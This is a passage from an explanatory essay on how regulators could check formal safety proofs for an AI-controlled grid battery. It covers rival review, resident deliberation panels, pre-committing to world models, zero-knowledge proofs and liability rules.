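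Rivals can also share a blind spot. Suppose three firms each have a 0.5 chance of noticing a particular hazard. If they notice it independently, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

If all three train their engineers from the same textbooks, or search for hazards with the same AI model, they may all notice a given hazard or all miss it, and the probability stays at 0.5. In the theory, rivals compete to reveal what they know. Competition gives them a reason to investigate further, but they can't reveal something none of them has found.

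Competition between facts also differs from competition between interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that when rival persuaders offer models of the same data, the receiver can learn little. A regulator who invites rivals should therefore reward evidence that others can check. The objection that a model ignores heat is useful, but a measurement of a conductor sagging at 100 MW is much harder to explain away.

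Rivals need to read the world model to challenge it, and some will use that access to copy it or to delay a competitor with objections. If each objection takes two working days to check, 300 objections would occupy one reviewer for 600 working days. The regulator could charge a fee for each objection and refund it if the objection proves correct. This would discourage the weakest objections, but it would also discourage residents with little money from objecting.

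A developer's employees and customers often know more about its choices than its rivals do. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. An engineer whose managers dropped temperature from a world model could tell a regulator exactly where to look, but only if the engineer understood that the omission mattered.

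### Deliberation by the people at risk

One proposal is for the people who would bear the risk to decide together which outcomes the specification forbids and how much risk is acceptable. In the town with the battery, a panel of residents could hear from engineers, discuss the options and agree on a list of outcomes to prevent. The residents would almost certainly mention the hospital, which the developer's specification left unprotected. They would be much less likely to know that a hot conductor can carry less current, so deliberation is better suited to correcting the specification than the world model.

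ARIA is funding six teams to connect its technical work with law, government and public values. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads one on combining people's safety preferences. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI is working on AI systems that follow the law, which could supply constraints that legislatures have already debated. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to encourage better formal models of society. The other two teams work on the governance of organisations that do advanced AI research and on privacy-preserving verification. ARIA's account of the teams covers planned work, such as deliberation procedures and legal frameworks, and includes no results. In May 2026 Ammann still listed the central questions as open challenges, so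 the case for deliberation in GS AI rests on argument so far.

Combining preferences is difficult even when everyone is well informed. Suppose the town must decide whom to disconnect first in an emergency: the factory, the east side or the west side. Three equally large groups of residents rank the options like this:

| Group | First to disconnect | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Factory | East side | West side |
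| B | East side | West side | Factory |
| C | West side | Factory | East side |

Two groups out of three would disconnect the factory before the east side, and two would disconnect the east side before the west side. But two would also disconnect the west side before the factory, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the town votes on the factory against the east side and then puts the winner against the west side, the west side is disconnected first. If it starts with the east side against the west side, the factory is disconnected first.

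Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. A developer that drafts the questions for a residents' panel could regain much of its influence over the specification, with apparent public approval. The choice of panel also matters, because residents can accept a risk that falls mainly on repair crews from another town or on people not yet born.

Deliberation also takes time, so a panel that meets for six weekends cannot reconsider its decision each time the developer changes the controller. It could set lasting priorities, such as keeping the hospital supplied, and leave others to translate them into a formal specification. The reviewer would then have to check that the specification matches the panel's priorities.

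### Committing to a model in advance

A developer that can revise its assumptions until a proof succeeds may end up with a valid proof for an unsafe controller. A regulator can reduce this risk by making the developer commit to the world model and specification before attempting the proof. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients.

The developer could commit to a model without publishing it by filing a digital fingerprint of the model with the regulator, then revealing the model with the finished proof. The regulator would recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the one on file. The regulator must also limit the number of filings, since a developer could otherwise register 20 models and reveal only the one that worked.

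The benefit depends on how many attempts the developer can make. In the earlier example, a safe controller passed under any one model with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1. From even odds, a proof left the probability of an unsafe controller at 0.11 after one attempt and at 0.47 if the developer was free to make 20. If the regulator allows three attempts, an unsafe controller passes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 and a safe one with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. A proof then leaves the probability that the controller is unsafe at

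0.271 ÷ (0.271 + 0.992) ≈ 0.21

Three attempts would let an engineer learn from a failed proof and correct an honest mistake, at the cost of weaker evidence.

The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to find a model that yields a proof before committing to one. When an AI system can attempt a proof overnight, the developer can try all 20 models in private before filing anything. A commitment therefore limits the developer more if it is made before the developer could have known which assumptions it needs. A town could require the developer to file the demand model before anyone chooses the size of the battery. The regulator could also leave the demand limit blank at filing and let the grid company supply it later.

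A less strict arrangement is to keep a record of changes, so that the developer may revise the model as often as it likes but the reviewer sees each version. Ammann wants ARIA's record-keeping tools to identify which constraint a change violates when two versions conflict, which would be much more useful to a reviewer than a list of altered lines. The same design lets each AI agent work on its own copy and share changes later, so a developer could leave an attempt out of the record by never sharing the copy that contains it.

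Records can also make a team less candid. Engineers who expect a regulator to read every draft may stop writing down their doubts, such as the note "capacity after eight years". To prevent this, a reviewer would have to treat failed proofs as a normal part of engineering and be suspicious only of changes that nobody can justify.

### Secrets and zero-knowledge proofs

Several of these arrangements require a developer to disclose its model, but there can be good reasons to keep it secret. A detailed model of a power grid would show a saboteur which line to attack. A model that predicts which DNA sequences are dangerous could help someone who wanted to make one. Disclosure could also reveal ordinary trade secrets, such as the design of a battery cell.

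A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For example, a person could use a credential to prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. Ammann lists these proofs among the techniques that could keep sensitive information out of a certificate, but says they need further work before they are suitable for this. Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang lead ARIA's project on the subject.

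What a zero-knowledge proof is worth to a reviewer depends on what it hides. Suppose the developer hides the world model, and proves only this statement, in which h is a fingerprint:

there is a model m with fingerprint h such that ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − ε

The reviewer learns that the controller is safe under some set of assumptions, which is true of almost any controller. The hidden model might limit demand to 90 MW, in which case a controller that never used the battery would pass. It might also contain a contradiction, in which case every controller would pass. Even with flawless cryptography, the reviewer would know less than they would from an ordinary proof whose assumptions they could challenge.

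Hiding the controller instead is much more useful. The developer would publish m, ψ and ε, and prove that

there is a policy π with fingerprint h such that ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − ε

The reviewer could then examine every assumption and compare h with the installed controller's fingerprint, without seeing how the controller works. The published model would have to include details such as rounding, because the reviewer could not inspect the network for weights that exploit them.

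If the model must stay secret, the developer could prove selected facts about it, such as that it allows the conditions recorded on every day in the grid company's records. A reviewer could check in this way whether the model permits demand of 112 MW. But the reviewer would have to think of each question, and could not read through the model and notice that it leaves out temperature. The developer could show the model to a few reviewers bound to secrecy, but this would exclude the many other readers who might have spotted the gap.

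### Liability for harms outside the model

A legislature could also let developers write any model they choose but make them pay for harms the model did not predict. This helps when developers know more than regulators, because it gives developers a reason to find and fix hazards without anyone else having to name them beforehand.

That reason is weaker when the developer can't pay for all the damage. Suppose a battery has a 1 in 50 chance of a major fire during its life, and the fire would do €500 million of damage. The expected damage is €10 million, so a €3 million system that prevents the fire is worth buying. But a start-up with assets of €40 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only €800,000. Since this is less than the price of the system, the start-up saves money by leaving the fire out of its world model and not buying the protection.

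Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that covered the full €500 million would charge at least €10 million for the unprotected battery, and the developer would then prefer to spend €3 million on protection. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the world model. However, it would know no more than any other outsider about the chance of fire, and if it had not thought of fire it would charge too little.

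If a rule makes developers pay only for hazards they knew about, they gain by avoiding studies that would reveal hazards. Making them pay whether or not they knew removes that gain. If the rule covers only hazards missing from the model, developers can avoid paying by adding every hazard they can think of and giving each one a negligible probability. The rule would therefore also have to cover hazards that the model includes but badly understates.

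Strict liability can also discourage useful products, because developers may stay out of the market if nobody will insure a new kind of system. Many countries addressed this problem for nuclear power by holding operators liable for accidents regardless of fault, requiring them to carry insurance, and capping their liability. The cap makes insurance possible but leaves the public to bear any losses above it. The threat of having to pay does little to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt both the developer and its insurer, so protection has to come from requirements set before the system is switched on.
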